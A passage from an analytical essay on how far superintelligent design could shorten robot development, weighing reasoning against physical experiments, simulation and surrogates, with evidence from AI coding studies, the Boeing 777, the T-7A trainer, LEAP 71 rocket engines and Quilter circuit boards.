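Software development shows how weak links work in practice, because AI already does much of one step, writing code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared the two groups 21 to 30 weeks after the start.

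One study added up the effects of three generations of tools: software that completes a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Together these raised the amount of code to about 17 times its previous level. Commits, the batches of changes that programmers save, rose by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, but releases, the finished versions that go to users, rose by only 30%. More new apps also appeared in the big app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

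Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates the gap. The researchers included commits by agents that work alone, but counted those agents' effect on releases as zero because they can't publish a release. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

The 30% is also less certain than it looks. Among the agents that work alongside a programmer, Anthropic's Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimates for the GitHub and OpenAI tools were close to zero and imprecise. The study is observational, so developers may have adopted AI when they were getting busier anyway. As a check, the study included the same comparison for two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with about 109% for the agents that work alongside a programmer, so busyness probably explains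 only a small part of the gain in coding.

Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. Their estimates imply that even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59%. They consider this suggestive because their model greatly simplifies software development. Amdahl's law roughly implies that if writing code took almost no work and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that writing code had been about a quarter of the work of producing a release.

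The 30% is a poor forecast of what superintelligence could do for software, because the bottlenecks were mostly people reviewing, testing and polishing, which a superintelligence could also do. The late stages are harder to speed up for robots, which need moulds and have to be run on rigs until they wear out. *AI boosts worker productivity* (Eastwood) reports that Demirer advises software firms to move resources to the end of the process, such as merging and releasing code. If design work were free, a robot maker could do much the same by spending its money on toolmakers, test rigs and extra prototypes.

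## Can better reasoning take the place of experiments?

In the hypothetical project, cutting five build-test rounds to two saves more time than making design instant. Whether a superintelligent designer could cut that many rounds depends on how much of what engineers learn from hardware could be worked out beforehand. Some writers think nearly all of it could be, because people make poor use of what they observe. Others think most of it has to come from physical trials, which can't be sped up.

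### How much one observation can tell

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, used a story to argue that few trials can be enough. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagines a world where one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential, instead of one in a million. One day the stars start to flicker, sending one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which seem to form a single picture from another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. By then physicists have guessed that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and after a few more pictures they know much of that universe's physics. Eventually they take over the senders' world in three days by the senders' clock.

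Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might consider Newton's theory more likely.

He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. So finding the right one among N equally likely possibilities takes at least log₂ N bits. If a strange noise on a test rig has 1,000 equally likely causes, ten perfect yes-or-no tests could find the right one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

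Most tests give less than a full bit. If a part has a probability p of passing, the result is worth on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail test gives one bit of information on average if the part is equally likely to pass or fail, but only 0.29 bits if the part passes 95% of the time. So a team learns slowly if it mostly builds things to confirm that they work. It could learn much more by recording the torque, heat and sound of each test instead of just whether the part passed. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for these recordings, since a better mind would presumably learn more from them.

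The claim about the apple is weaker. Critics reply that general relativity is far more complicated than Newton's theory and that nothing about a falling apple requires it. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would consider the theory, but an engineer has to know that a particular gear will hold. He also notes that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A torque reading from a new gear may give almost no information about the state of its grease a year later.

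The physicists in his story must also wait for pictures. The third picture is the first to show how motion changes, and they have to make a major revision to their best theory when they see it. Thinking harder would not have got them that picture sooner.

### Designs that work when first built

Engineers can also work without exact knowledge. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building machines atom by atom, points out in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that scientists look for exact laws while engineers only need something to perform well enough. A bridge designer needs to know that the stress in a cable is less than the stress that would break it, but not the exact value of either. Drexler expects engineers to design many molecular machines on computers before anyone can build them, which he calls designing ahead. If they leave enough margin for error and prepare alternatives, many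 of the machines should work the first time.

The tendons of a robot finger show what the margin costs. A cable that slides around curved guides loses some of its pull to friction. To get a force F at the finger, the motor has to pull with

T = F × e^(μθ),

where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the total angle of the bends in radians. Suppose the bends add up to half a turn (θ = 3.14) and the designer knows only that μ is between 0.05 and 0.15. The motor then has to pull 1.17 times as hard as the finger in the best case and 1.60 times in the worst. A designer who assumes the worst needs no friction test but has to fit a stronger motor and cable. That is easy in a bridge and hard in a forearm that is already cramped and hot.

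Drexler uses Leonardo da Vinci to show when designing ahead works. Leonardo drew ball bearings about three centuries before anyone used them, and he could trust the drawings because he understood geometry and leverage. His flying machines could never have worked, because nobody knew how to calculate the forces on a wing. The layout of a gearbox, like Leonardo's bearings, can be worked out from well-understood principles. How its teeth wear with a particular grease is probably harder to predict than how the bearings would work, but easier than the forces on a wing were in Leonardo's time.

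Drexler is also more confident about molecular machines than a designer can be about robots. He says atoms come ready-made and perfectly standardised, so material properties and manufacturing accuracy cause no separate problems. But the cast gear housings used in robots vary from one to the next, and some have hidden pores.

Having a design early doesn't help if nobody can make the parts. *Unbounding the Future* (Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, 1991) explains that Leonardo's chain drives and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer both needed more precise parts than their makers could get. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses the objection that even a complete, correct design might not speed development if laboratories are too primitive to build it. This problem is smaller for robots, since factories can already cut gears and wind motors. A superintelligent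 designer could have drawings for the mass-produced version ready while the first prototype is still being tested.

The designer can also choose designs partly because they are easy to predict and quick to test. Using a part that needs no paint, for example, avoids waiting for paint to dry. For a finger, the designer might use a well-documented steel instead of a new alloy, or a removable joint that can run alone on a rig. The gain could be large, because how fast a field advances depends heavily on how long it takes to try an idea. *The Spiral of Capability*, another chapter of the 1991 book by Drexler and his co-authors, compares spaceflight, where trying a new idea can take years or decades, with software, where it takes minutes or hours.

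But the most predictable design is rarely the lightest or cheapest. Oversized motors might be acceptable in a small first fleet, but they would be more of a problem for a company selling robots to households. Extra margin is also hardest to add where the robot has the least space.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, first published in 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes the case for many trials. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that thinking about a problem smartly enough will solve it. He was answering a scenario in which a new superintelligence designs proteins within hours, orders them from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology two days later.

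Kelly says no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because the answer isn't there. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. He expects simulations to help, but says people would still have to check them against the real thing, at the speed it happens.

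Kelly accepts that superintelligence would accelerate science but doesn't estimate by how much. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a robot could be designed and proven in a week, but we can't use it to work out whether a project needs five rounds of prototyping or two.

In the reply *Think Twice* (2013), a blogger divides the dispute into how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to. On data, the blogger lists inventions that came long after people had everything needed to make them. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet microscopes good enough to reveal cells came only in the seventeenth century. The blogger suggests that a smarter mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns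 from a thousand.

The balloons show that people can overlook an idea for a very long time, but not that the first balloon would have flown without trials. No measurement supports the figure of ten against a thousand. We also remember these cases because they turned out well. Many ideas that looked just as good on paper must have failed when somebody built them.

The blogger proposes running experiments faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and choosing better ones. One drug-testing machine already runs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using tiny drops of each compound. Experimenters could shrink other trials too. Instead of dropping weights from a tower, they could drop a diamond grain the size of a cell in a tiny vacuum chamber.

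Scaled-down tests work for gravity, which pulls on the grain and the weight in the same way. Wear is harder to scale down, because a gear one-tenth the size has a different ratio of surface to volume and an oil film that is thick compared with its teeth. Running tests on several rigs at once would help a robot maker more.

The blogger also says that the AI would need real experiments to check the models, and could then use the checked parts millions of times faster than real time. This is close to Kelly's position, but Kelly thinks the checking will keep limiting the pace, while the blogger expects each check to settle so much that few will be needed. A reader of Kelly's essay similarly argued that experimenting on a detailed digital copy of something is a kind of thinking, but added that the copy won't cover everything.

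### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working 10 to 100 times faster than people. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add very little. He asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and lists five things that limit how much it helps. The examples in the last column below are not his.

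| Limit | Amodei's example | In a robot forearm |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed | A gear has to turn until it wears |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the data to choose between theories of particles | Nobody has measured the friction of a new cable coating |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies that attract each other | The exact way a loose bundle of cables moves |
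| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Safety certification |
| Physical laws | Chips become unreliable if the transistors are too dense | A small motor can shed only so much heat |

The most important limit for robots is the speed of the outside world, which Amodei says constrains hardware and materials science, among other things. He adds that scientists often need to run many experiments in sequence, each building on the last. A big project may therefore take a minimum amount of time that greater intelligence cannot reduce.

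He expects these limits to loosen with time as intelligence finds ways around them, for example by inventing a laboratory method that answers a question that used to require live animals. An AI could also design a first round of experiments that yields more information, so that the second round can focus on the important questions.

For robots, the equivalent would be a new wear test that gives the same verdict in less time. But somebody first has to show that the two tests agree. Suppose the old test takes 18 weeks and the new one takes 2, and the team runs the old test once to check the new one. For n designs in a row, the old method takes 18n weeks and the new one takes

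18 + 2n weeks.

For one design, the new test takes 20 weeks and the old one takes 18. For three designs, the new test takes 24 weeks against 54, and for ten it takes 38 against 180. A company can also run the check while it does other work, or use old gears whose history it knows. So finding a way around a limit would help the first superintelligent robot project less than the fifth.

In a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objected that Amodei couldn't be confident that there were no ways to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know the minimum time these steps take. But it doesn't show that a shortcut exists for any particular step, and a forecast of robots within months needs shortcuts for most of the slow steps at about the same time.

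Amodei's optimism about biology also rests on facts that may not hold for robots. He thinks more talented researchers could make the big discoveries at least ten times faster, partly because most of these discoveries are independent, so many teams can work at once. He notes that biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. A robot's faults depend on each other more, because one fault often hides the next.

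### Three kinds of ignorance

Engineers run experiments for different reasons, though both sides talk about them as if they were all alike. Sometimes engineers know the physics, but the calculation would take too much computing. Sometimes they need to measure a value they don't know. Experiments can also reveal failures that nobody had considered.

**Known physics that takes too much computing.** The laws that govern heat, air and steel inside a robot's forearm are well understood, but solving the equations in full detail can take more computing than a project has available. Engineers then build the part and measure it instead. Better reasoning can replace many of these trials, because the known laws already determine the results. A superintelligence could find faster methods or better approximations, and could work out which details don't matter.

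Chaotic systems are the exception because small errors grow exponentially in them, so more computing or better measurement extends predictions very little. If an error grows tenfold every second, an initial measurement a million times more precise lets the designer predict only six seconds further ahead. But engineers seldom need that kind of prediction. They want to know how hot a cable will get or how far it will swing at most, and can usually estimate this without tracking every movement.

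Nobody can deduce from general principles how much a particular grease will reduce friction on a particular surface, because it depends on the finish of the metal, the additives in the grease and the dirt that gets in. Reading the literature can narrow the range, and a generous design margin can make the exact number unimportant. Otherwise somebody has to measure it, though one well-chosen experiment is often enough.

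For the finger tendon, the experiment takes a few minutes. Hang a weight from the cable, pull it up slowly at a steady speed and then let it down at the same speed. Friction adds to the force on the way up and reduces it on the way down, so

μ = ln(T_up / T_down) / 2θ.

If the motor pulls with 13.7 newtons to raise the weight and 7.3 to lower it, and the bends still add up to half a turn, μ is 0.10. The weight cancels out, so the designer doesn't need to know it exactly. The designer can then plan for a pull of 1.37 times the finger force instead of 1.60, plus a small margin for differences between cables. A good designer would repeat the measurement hot and cold on the same afternoon.

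Some constants take much longer to measure. Kelly's collider also measures what physicists can't deduce, and it takes years to build. Constants can also change with age. Measuring the friction of a new cable takes minutes, but measuring its friction after a year of bending takes a year, unless there is a reliable way to age the cable faster.

A designer can't calculate the risk of a failure nobody has thought of, or pick an experiment to look for it. Drexler gives a parallel from space exploration. Before the Voyager probe's cameras were built, scientists correctly predicted how good its pictures of Saturn's rings would be, but they couldn't predict the surprising things in the pictures.

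A superintelligence would foresee more possible faults than a human designer. The forearm fault that Figure found at the BMW plant seems like one a careful designer could have foreseen, and a superintelligence would have read every public report of a cable failing. Many faults that surprise one company are probably familiar to somebody in another industry.

A longer list also brings more to check. In a machine with n parts, the number of pairs that could interfere with each other is

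n(n − 1) / 2.

Halving the number of parts in a design removes about three quarters of the pairs that could interact unexpectedly. A hundred parts make 4,950 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. This helps explain why simple designs need fewer trials. When Figure removed the circuit board and the moving cables from the forearm, it also removed every interaction that involved them.

The only reliable way to find failures that nobody anticipated is to run the robot for a long time under varied conditions, with enough sensors to detect problems before they cause a breakdown. Generous safety margins protect against some of these failures, since a thicker shaft also survives unexpected loads, but they don't help when, say, a cleaning fluid makes a seal swell.

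The number of rounds depends on the mix of these three kinds of fault. Suppose a human team's first four builds fail, revealing twelve faults, and the fifth works. The team could have predicted five of the faults by calculation and found four with simple bench measurements, but the other three were complete surprises. A designer who reasons perfectly and runs the bench tests first would avoid nine of the faults, but would still need at least two rounds, one to find the surprises and one to show that the fixes work. If each surprise hides the next, the designer needs four rounds, only one fewer than the human team. So removing three quarters of the faults might save one to three rounds.

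To get below two rounds, the designer would have to foresee every serious problem or leave enough margin to avoid it. I expect this to become realistic for a simple gripper long before it does for a hand with twenty motors.

### Evidence from machines that choose experiments

An early argument for Yudkowsky's view drew on two research systems that his readers discussed on LessWrong. Adam, a robot scientist from the universities of Cambridge and Aberystwyth, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them. A program from Cornell University found laws of motion in recordings of simple mechanical systems such as swinging pendulums. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, one participant argued that neither system would deduce general relativity from a blade of grass, but that if narrow programs could make simple discoveries far faster than people,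 we should think it more likely that a superintelligence could make hard ones. The pendulum is an easy test, though, because its parts don't wear out and a short recording contains nearly everything that matters about it.

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., 2023) provides a more useful comparison for manufacturing. Engineers and algorithms competed to tune a chip-making step in which a plasma etches tiny holes into a wafer. They adjusted the settings, paid for each trial and tried to reach the target at the lowest total cost. A computer model simulated the etching machine so that the contest would be fair.

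The engineers did better in the early stages, and the algorithms were much cheaper close to the target, where small adjustments matter. Having an expert engineer start and an algorithm finish worked best, cutting the cost of reaching the target by about half compared with engineers working alone.

The engineers' early lead supports the optimists, because it suggests that knowing how a process works can replace some trials. The algorithms used no knowledge of chemistry, and a system that combined an expert's knowledge with an algorithm's methodical search might save more than half. The results date from 2023, before AI models had much engineering skill, so they are weak evidence of what superintelligence could do.

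The contest mainly tested the search for good settings, which is most like finding unmeasured constants. It couldn't test for failures nobody had thought of, because a simulated machine can break only in the ways its programmers included. Halving the cost of tuning a known process is therefore weak evidence about how many times a robot hand has to break before it works.

Robot makers could test this with their old records. They could give an AI the drawings of an early prototype, have it list the faults it expects, and compare the list with what broke. Figure's first forearm would be a good prototype to start with. The test would need an AI that hadn't read about the prototype's faults, and the company would have to count false alarms as well as hits, since a list of ten thousand possible faults would include nearly every real one but save no time.

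## How far can simulation replace prototypes?

Simulations let engineers calculate some of the results they would otherwise have to measure, such as how far a bracket bends. If a simulation is accurate enough, a team can skip the prototype it would have built to get the same number.

### How engineers build a simulation and check it

The usual method for solid parts is finite-element analysis. Take one segment of a robot finger, a small aluminium bar. A program divides the drawing of the bar into thousands of small blocks, called elements, which meet at shared points. Each element behaves like a stiff spring, and its stiffness follows from its size and the metal. The engineer then sets the boundary conditions, meaning where something holds the bar and what pushes on it. The program solves for all the movements together:

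K u = f,

where f lists the forces at the points, u the movements and K the stiffnesses that connect them. From the movements the program works out the stress in each element, and the engineer compares that with what the metal can bear.

A plain bar held at one end is simple enough to check by formula. With a force F at the free end, it bends by

δ = 4FL³ / (E w t³),

where L is its length, w its width, t its thickness and E the stiffness of the metal. A bar 40 mm long, 10 mm wide and 8 mm thick bends by about 0.0145 mm under 20 newtons. A coarse mesh of elements might give 0.0138 mm, and one with elements half the size 0.0143. With common elements, halving the size cuts the error to about a quarter, so the engineer can estimate the exact answer by adding a third of the last change. That gives 0.0145 again.

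Agreement of this kind shows only that the program solves its equations correctly. To find out whether they are the right equations for the real bar, engineers glue strain gauges to it, load it and compare the readings with the simulation. They often then adjust inputs they were unsure of, such as how firmly a screw holds the bar, until the simulation matches the readings. The adjusted model will agree with that test, so a fair check uses a load or shape that wasn't used in the adjustment. A company that has checked its models against hundreds of brackets can reasonably skip the test on the next similar one.

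### What simulation gets right and wrong in a robot hand

Errors differ between phenomena partly because some results magnify errors in the inputs. If a result varies as the nth power of an input, a small percentage error in the input becomes about n times as large in the result. In the formula for the bar, E has a power of one, and handbook values for aluminium are accurate to within a percent or two. Thickness has a power of three, so a bar that is 1% too thin bends about 3% further, which is still a small error.

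Fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads, is much more sensitive. Engineers often describe the number of load cycles N before a part breaks as

N = C / Sᵐ,

where S is the stress and C and m come from tests. If m is 5, a stress 10% higher than the calculated one shortens the life by 38%. Identical parts in the same test also break at quite different times. The ratings in the table are rough, since they depend on the design and on how much data the maker already has.

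| What the designer wants to know | How well simulation predicts it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| How far a finger segment bends | Often within a few percent | True thickness, firmness of the joints |
| Whether rigid parts collide as the hand closes | Very well | Loose cables, which can lie in many positions |
| How air flows along a smooth cooling duct | Well | Air breaking away from the walls at sharp corners |
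| How much pull a tendon loses to friction | Poorly until somebody measures the friction | Coating, dirt, temperature |
| How much play (backlash) the gears have | Only as a range | Small differences between parts, then wear |
| How fast gear teeth wear | Often wrong several times over | Lubricant, surface finish, debris |
| When a bending cable breaks | Often wrong several times over | Strands rubbing against each other inside |
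| Whether a seal still keeps dust out after a year | Poorly | Rubber that swells, stiffens or loses its shape |
| How hot a packed forearm gets | Poorly until somebody measures it | Thin gaps between parts |

A robot hand's precision can depend on dimensions that no drawing fixes, such as the exact distance between two gears. If that distance is off by Δa, the play between the gear teeth, called backlash, changes by about 2Δa tan α, where α is the pressure angle, usually 20 degrees. An error of 0.02 mm therefore changes the backlash by 0.015 mm. On a joint gear with a radius of 5 mm, and with the fingertip 80 mm from the joint, the tip can move by an extra 0.23 mm. That is about 16 times the bending of the bar, which the simulation predicted accurately. If the factory knows how much its parts vary, a simulation can give the likely spread of backlash across a thousand hands, but it cannot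 give the backlash of the next hand made.

Heat in a forearm is similar. Suppose a motor gives off 5 watts, and all of it crosses a thin layer of air to a housing with 10 square centimetres of facing surface. The motor is then hotter than the housing by

ΔT = P d / (k A),

where P is the heat, d the thickness of the gap, k the conductivity of air (0.026 watts per metre per degree) and A the area. A gap of 0.05 mm makes the motor about 10°C hotter, and a gap of 0.2 mm makes it 38°C hotter. The physics of this is simple, but the simulation needs a gap that nobody knows until the parts exist. Thermal paste conducts at least 40 times better than air and would cut the 38 degrees to about one, so the gap would hardly matter. A good designer can remove many of these uncertainties by choosing the design carefully, as with the well-documented steel in the previous section.

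Wear is harder to avoid. The standard estimate, Archard's law, says that the volume of metal worn away is

V = c F s / H,

where F is the force pressing the surfaces together, s the distance they slide and H the hardness. The number c comes from experiment, and it can differ by a factor of a thousand or more between well-oiled and dry surfaces. A superintelligent designer might try to calculate c from the atoms up. But a cubic millimetre of steel contains about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ atoms, millions of times more than the largest atom-by-atom simulations have included, and those cover tiny fractions of a second. Some coarser method may do much better than today's, but it would still need to know the finish of the real teeth and the dirt in the real grease.

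Simulation is best at finding the faults that a first prototype would show within an hour, such as parts that collide or a bracket that flexes too much. It is weakest at finding faults that appear after weeks of running. A team that relies on it may skip some early rounds of prototyping but still need the late ones.

### Learned surrogates

Design would still take time even if an AI thinks much faster than humans, because detailed simulations can be slow. To simulate airflow, engineers divide the space around an object into millions or even billions of points, and a single run can take hours or days. For a designer who thinks 200 times as fast as a human, waiting a day for a simulation would be like a human waiting more than six months.

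A surrogate model avoids most of the wait. Engineers run a conventional simulation on many different designs, then train a neural network to predict the result from a design's shape and boundary conditions, without solving the equations again. Anand (2025), in *AI and the Promise of Hardware Iteration at Software Speed*, says this can cut days to seconds. Anand works at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the article invites founders in this field to get in touch, so the firm has an interest in promoting an optimistic view. His best example is weather forecasting, where AI models from Huawei and Google DeepMind cut computing time by a factor of about 100,000 with accuracy comparable to the best existing models.

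The computing for the training runs needn't delay the project. A thousand simulations of five hours each would take one machine seven months, but a thousand machines could finish them in five hours.

Training data limits how far surrogates can replace prototypes. A surrogate trained on simulations inherits their mistakes, so if the simulation assumed the wrong gap around the motor, the surrogate will predict the wrong temperature. The weather models learned from decades of observations as well as from simulations, and nobody has a comparable record of gears and cables wearing out in robot hands. Even some of the standard data on jet engine wear is simulated. NASA generated its C-MAPSS collection with an engine simulator, though *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of AI across academic fields, lists it as real-world data.

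A surrogate is also unreliable on designs unlike those in its training data, and a search for the best design tends to end up at such designs. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 3%, and a designer uses it to pick the best of 10,000 designs that are in fact equally good. If the errors are independent, the chosen design will look nearly 12% better than it is, because the search selects the design with the largest error in its favor. Running that design through the full simulation will reveal this error, but not one that both models share.

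Anand accepts that engineers hardly use these tools yet. There are no good benchmarks for comparing them, and engineers distrust them most for machines that carry people or a lot of energy. Faster simulation alone would save only a modest amount of time. If two of the eight design weeks in each round of the invented 120-week project are spent waiting for simulations, making simulations instant would save ten weeks. Trying thousands of designs in simulation before building one would save more, because the project would need fewer rounds.

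### An airliner designed on screen

Boeing's 777 is the classic example of a computer replacing a physical model. Engineers built full-size mock-ups of earlier airliners to check whether pipes, wires and brackets fitted together. Boeing drew the 777 in 3D on computers and built a mock-up of the nose to check that the method worked. The method worked so well that Boeing cancelled the other mock-ups.

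The computer replaced the physical test of fit, which is a matter of geometry, but the company still ran physical tests of strength, fatigue and behaviour in the air. It bent the wings of one airframe upwards until they broke, at 154% of the highest load it expected in service, where the rules required 150%. It loaded another airframe repeatedly to imitate years of flying, and flew nine aircraft in a test programme that lasted about 11 months.

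Development time did not shrink either. The 777 took 56 months from its launch in October 1990 to its entry into service in June 1995. The smaller 767, which Boeing developed without this method, took 50 months, from July 1978 to September 1982. The comparison is loose, because the 777 was a larger and more advanced aircraft, and Boeing may have used the savings to improve it rather than deliver it sooner.

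### The T-7A and its ejection seats

Two decades later the US Air Force made much stronger claims for digital engineering, which means designing and checking a product in linked computer models that serve as the single record of the design. According to the Air Force's *Air Force acquisition executive unveils next e-Plane, publishes digital engineering guidebook*, this method let Boeing and its Swedish partner Saab design and build the T-7A, a pilot training jet, in 36 months, which nobody had managed since the 1950s. Will Roper, then the service's head of acquisition, wrote that such models "replace real-world prototyping and testing".

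Boeing won the T-7A contract in September 2018. The jet was due in service in 2024, but The Aviationist's *T-7A Red Hawk Ejection System Clears High-Speed Test, Addressing Earlier Safety Deficiencies* (2025) put the date at 2027 or later. The main fault was in the escape system, which has to throw the canopy clear and fire the seats out of a fast aircraft. The Air Force wanted it to suit a wider range of body sizes than older seats did, but it performed badly with mannequins at the small end of the range. Engineers have little data to check a simulation against in cases like this.

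In May 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told reporters that digital engineering was "over-hyped", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He had tried to get proper data, and his ballpark estimate was that it saved about 20% of time and cost. He valued the way the models let government and company engineers work on the same up-to-date design. He said a team can trust its model for a small improvement to an existing machine, but something radically new needs at least as much testing as before. He recalled that companies designing the F-35 fighter had told officials their engineering was good enough to do without tests.

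A 20% saving would take the invented robot project from 120 weeks to 96. Kendall's figure describes human organisations using 2023 tools, so it is weak evidence of what superintelligence could save. His point about new designs probably applies more widely, because better engineers would start with the same gaps in the data.

Roper replied that the contract was to blame. Boeing had agreed to develop the jet for a fixed price and had already lost more than $1.1 billion, he told Breaking Defense in August 2023. He called the aircraft "a wonderful achievement in our first lesson on digital engineering". Roper was in charge of Air Force acquisition when Boeing won the contract, and he later co-founded Istari, which sells digital-engineering software, so he has reason to defend the method. He had already conceded in The War Zone's *Air Force Boss Gives Reality Check On “Over-Hyped” Digital Engineering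 Revolution* that digital engineering "isn't magic" and that engineers have to decide whether they trust the underlying models.

Roper is right that contracts affect how fast a company fixes things. A fixed price may explain why Boeing was slow to pay for more tests, but it doesn't explain why the first escape system failed with small mannequins. Roper also points to Formula One teams, which put hundreds of sensors on each car and keep correcting their models with the data. Those teams run their cars on a track all season, so their example supports combining simulation with a lot of physical running.

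The 36 months also covered only two demonstrators, which Boeing built for the competition that led to the contract. In *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) calls them "substantially different" from the five development aircraft that followed, and it won't use their data in its final evaluation. The digital tools may still have made assembly easier. Boeing told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, that the tools had cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80%.

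The delay only partly supports the sceptics. An ejection test on a rocket sled takes seconds, yet more than 15 months passed between a sled test in late 2021 and the next successful one in February 2023. Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* reports this gap from a GAO study. The test office counted 22 sled and similar events in the whole escape-system programme, 17 of them complete by its report for 2025. At one event a month, all 22 would have taken less than two years. Most of the lost time must therefore have gone into redesign, contracts, parts and waiting for the next test. A superintelligent designer could do the redesign much faster, and a well-run programme could cut the waiting.

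Later delays have similar causes. GAO's 2026 annual assessment of weapon programmes attributes the slow flight testing to extra engineering analysis, late software, and aircraft left idle by a lack of spare parts and maintenance staff. None of these is a physical process with a fixed duration. GAO also notes that the programme uses a digital model but has never planned a digital twin, a virtual copy that engineers keep updating with data from the real aircraft. On that evidence, the T-7A is not a full test of Roper's idea.

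The fixes were working by April 2025. A redesigned canopy system and a new seat-timing device kept both light and heavy mannequins safe in a simulated ejection at 450 knots, according to initial results in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *T-7A Red Hawk Completes Successful Escape System Sled Test*. *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the last sled test, at 550 knots, followed in November 2026. The Air Force had approved the first 14 production aircraft in April 2026, before the escape system had finished qualifying. It will approve each of the first three batches separately so that it can apply test results between approvals, according to Military Times' *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production* (2026).

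Seck (2026) writes in *Too easy to fly?* that the jet may formally enter service as soon as 2027. Programme officials told GAO that most development testing would end in April 2028 and the rest in May 2029. It took three years to produce a flying demonstrator, and getting from the contract to service will take at least nine more.

An Army helicopter, the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, is now a better test of Roper's idea. The Army calls it a "pathfinder" for digital engineering, and the programme has started work on a digital twin. The programme received two virtual prototypes in July 2025 and plans a first flight in early 2028, a schedule that its own reviewers rated as high risk.

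### Hardware that worked first time

Some companies do report machines that worked when first built. LEAP 71 designs rocket engines with Noyron, a program that turns a specification directly into a design ready for manufacture. Noyron consists largely of engineering rules, physics and manufacturing limits that people wrote into it, although some headlines use the label "AI designed". In June 2024 an engine it had designed fired successfully on its first day of testing. The University of Sheffield, which helped with the project, says the work went from preliminary design to a finished engine within weeks. It also says its guidance to LEAP 71 ensured that the engine worked first time, so some of the credit belongs to people who had tested rockets before.

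A second engine was an aerospike, a harder type in which the exhaust flows along a central spike. LEAP 71 developed it in weeks too, and it fired on the first attempt, according to TCT Magazine, a trade magazine for 3D printing. Fraunhofer's *From computational design to first-try hot-fire* gives the same account, but it isn't an independent source, because the German research institute treated the metal and one of its spin-offs printed the engine. A later aerospike reached its intended pressure, but the team could fire it only once because of trouble starting it, according to the 3D-printing site Stratified. Starting is brief and violent, and harder to calculate than steady burning. LEAP 71 then planned a better ignition system to improve startup and shutdown.

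Quilter sells software that lays out circuit boards, placing the components and routing the copper tracks between them. *Project Speedrun* describes its use on a small Linux computer with 843 components on two boards. The software took 27 hours to produce the layouts, and an engineer spent another 38.5 hours cleaning them up. The quote for doing all the work by hand was 428 hours. The first version of both boards worked. According to VentureBeat, Quilter says only about 10% of boards work correctly at the first revision. These are the company's own numbers, and the project is one it chose to publicise.

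The 10% is also the wrong comparison for this board. Quilter explains in its account of the preparation that it copied the circuit unchanged from a design published by the chip maker NXP, because it wanted to test only the layout. The 843 components form about 355,000 pairs that could interfere with each other, but NXP had already found out whether the circuit worked. Total time also fell by less than labour. One of the two boards took 12 hours of human work instead of the quoted 238, about a twentyfold saving, but it then needed three days to make and three to assemble. Design and manufacture together therefore went from about 36 working days to 7.5, a little under five times faster, without counting the software's running time.

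These cases were easier than a robot hand in several ways. The aerospike engine was printed as a single piece, so no parts had to fit together. Nothing slides in the engine's chamber or on the circuit board, so friction and wear hardly matter. The engine only had to survive a short burn, and the computer only had to run software on a bench. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) points out that cars and aircraft use boards of this class, but a board in a car also has to survive years of vibration and heat.

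Some parts of a robot resemble these cases. A superintelligent designer could plausibly get the forearm's circuit boards and solid brackets right on the first build, especially if the circuits follow a proven design. But the success of a rocket chamber is very weak evidence of whether a tendon will fray.

### AI agents as mechanical designers

AI agents can now run simulations and redesign parts based on the results. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) used a language model to improve a magnesium stent, a tiny mesh tube that holds an artery open. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the computer drawing but run only fifteen simulations. It achieved a one-third reduction in the strain the researchers wanted to lower, for $19 of model use. The reduction was about ten times the variation from simply rebuilding the stent model.

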